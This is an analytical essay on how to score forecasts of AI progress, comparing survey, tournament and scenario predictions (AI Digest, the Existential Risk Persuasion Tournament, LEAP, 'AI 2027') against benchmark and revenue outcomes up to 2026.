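The best scoring rule depends on the purpose. The log score suits someone deciding which of two forecasters to believe, because the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Brier score is better for averaging over many yes-or-no questions when one very bad forecast shouldn't decide the result. The CRPS suits a planner who wants to know how far off a forecast date was, though it penalizes a year too early and a year too late equally, and the two errors may not be equally bad for a government.

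None of these scores shows by itself whether a forecast did badly because its median was off or because its distribution was too wide or too narrow. The usual check on width is calibration, which means that over many questions, a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

### The AI Digest survey

In a survey that the website AI Digest began in late 2024, 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and they were not typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

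Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. SWE-bench Verified uses real software issues, Cybench uses problems from cybersecurity contests, OSWorld uses simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and somewhat more than a third did.

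| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
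| Americans naming advances in technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly accurate. The big exception was Cybench, partly because some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled when the two groups were combined.

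Revenue was the worst miss, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated baseline. The $4.7 billion baseline included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half arose because respondents didn't foresee revenue growing almost fivefold in a year. One respondent wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had also been too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of the usual view of how people get AI wrong.

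The last group of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Respondents were most doubtful that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons.

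Across all seven numerical questions, 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. (The interval figure for OSWorld may be out of date, because Epoch AI's appendix still uses an earlier result of 66% for that benchmark.) Because the intervals cover only seven outcomes, they are much weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent tests would be. If every respondent had given the same interval, each question would have shown either 0% or 100%. The figures for single questions are more useful. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low, but 70% of intervals still included the actual result of 82%, so most respondents knew they might be far off. On revenue, the median was wrong by nearly a factor of two, and many intervals were also too narrow.

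### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting three years ahead is harder than forecasting one year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had answers.

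AI progressed faster than both groups expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results on three language-model benchmarks and to an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
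| Score on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' log score for the gold medal was 5.4 bits, against 3.5 for the experts. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad. If we treat each group as one forecaster and the four results as independent, the combined Bayes factor is 65 in the experts' favour. But the results weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If we instead treat them as a single event and use each group's average probability, 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts, the factor is only 2.5. The correct factor is somewhere between 2.5 and 65, but nobody has measured it.

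Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. On climate technology the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

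Individual participants failed to outperform two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

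### LEAP and Todd's comparison

Few of the LEAP panel's questions have reached their closing dates, but Todd compared forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it.

On a question that has closed, most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total had passed $100 billion by July.

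In his forecasts for the panel, Todd predicted faster progress than most, but some of his forecasts were still far too slow. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then. Three of his five outcomes fell inside his stated intervals, and he underestimated progress on the other two. Five outcomes are too few to judge his calibration, because someone with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would see three or fewer of five outcomes fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

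He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small rises in low scores, where going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

A comparison made in October is biased toward finding that people underestimated progress. A record test score can't fall, so a forecast for December that the record has already passed is known to be too low, while a forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until December. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. This bias doesn't explain results such as FrontierMath, where AI passed the forecast by an enormous margin more than a year early, but the final tally for 2026 will probably look a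 little more balanced than Todd's.

He also judges company leaders generously. He writes that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well, but 18 months is three times as long as the leaders predicted.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed it, which could take years, so strictly the question is still open. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters seem to have been right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

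### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario contains no probabilities, so the scoring rules don't apply to it. The AI Futures Project instead compares the pace of actual events with the pace in *AI 2027*. The slowest benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which the scenario had rising from roughly 72 to 85 by mid-2025. It reached only about 74.5, so its progress was 2.5/13, or about a fifth, of the predicted pace.

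The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

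The overall figure depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gives 58–66%. This is reasonable, since the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, but it lowers the result.

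In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the rise may be because they stopped counting the computing predictions for late 2025 and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow. The worst numerical miss was public concern about AI, which the scenario predicted would rise much faster than one survey shows.

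The group turns a pace into a date by stretching the scenario from its publication in April 2025:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

*AI 2027* puts full automation of coding at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the date moves to mid-2027 (2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.6). A pace of 70% to 90% gives dates from October back to March 2027. The formula assumes a constant pace, but when the group first did this calculation, it expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

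Reaching 70–90% of the pace sounds like a near miss, but it depends on what the scenario stood for. Its timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, as Lifland recalls on the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but by publication that median was a year later. Stretching the 2.75 years from April 2025 to the end of 2027 by one more year is equivalent to a pace of 73%, so events have been moving at about the speed his median implied or somewhat faster. Lifland's median of 2031 corresponds to a pace of about 40%, and events have clearly beaten that so far. (He could still be right if progress slows later, which is part of what a later median allows for.)

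AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 mostly came true. Much as the scenario describes, AI agents for everyday tasks struggled to find users while coding agents spread quickly. It overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it at three to nine months when the real gap was at most about two. In a central event of the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects and concentrates on computing power. As far as the AI Futures Project can tell, this hasn't happened.

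Kokotajlo had already written a scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which covered the following five years. On Astral Codex Ten, one of his co-authors on *AI 2027* judged that he got nearly everything right, with exceptions such as the date of American limits on chip exports to China. He predicted them for mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. The AI Futures Project also grades its own work, but it publishes a spreadsheet of its numerical grades, so readers can check those.

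### From test scores to AGI dates

So far, a good record on questions like these hasn't shown whose AGI dates to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their accuracy score on these questions averaged −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk this century.

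One reason is that people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose AGI dates are more than a decade apart, largely because Erdil puts less weight on benchmark gains as evidence that AI is close to doing real jobs. If both predict 80% on a test and the result is 80%, they score equally well and have no reason to move their dates closer together.

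Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help much, because they tend to rise together. If the errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, five benchmarks give as much information as 1.7 independent questions, and fifty give as much as just under two. Forecasters would learn more from questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as how many tasks AI has taken over in a real company, or whether firms that adopt it need fewer staff.

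The outcomes used to score forecasts can also be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies optimize their models for well-known tests, and that test questions leak into training data. In one study, GPT-4 correctly filled in a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data. A forecaster who gave a low probability to a high MMLU score still lost points, even if some of that score came from memorized answers. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. These problems make the scores weaker evidence of ability, though they don't show that the scores are false.

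Sarma and colleagues' main objection is the more basic one that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Someone who is well calibrated on precise questions about the next year may be badly calibrated on a vague question about the next 30. They also see no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. They cite a review of 95 forecasts of AI timelines in which the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

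They also complain that outsiders rarely test the influential models and that few teams build competing ones. Outsiders such as titotal and Crox checked two of the models, but only after the forecasts had shaped opinion.

Forecasts are also hard to score because they can change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon might attract money that brings it closer, or alarm a government into slowing development. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume no such slowdown, so they couldn't be scored directly if one happened.

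Years without AGI provide a partial score for forecasts of when it will arrive. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, that will favor the 2045 ± 15 forecast over the 2029 ± 2 forecast by a factor of only 1.7. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2033, the factor will be 35. A more direct test of the tournament's participants comes in 2030, when a question resolves on whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he has, and the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1 if he hasn't.
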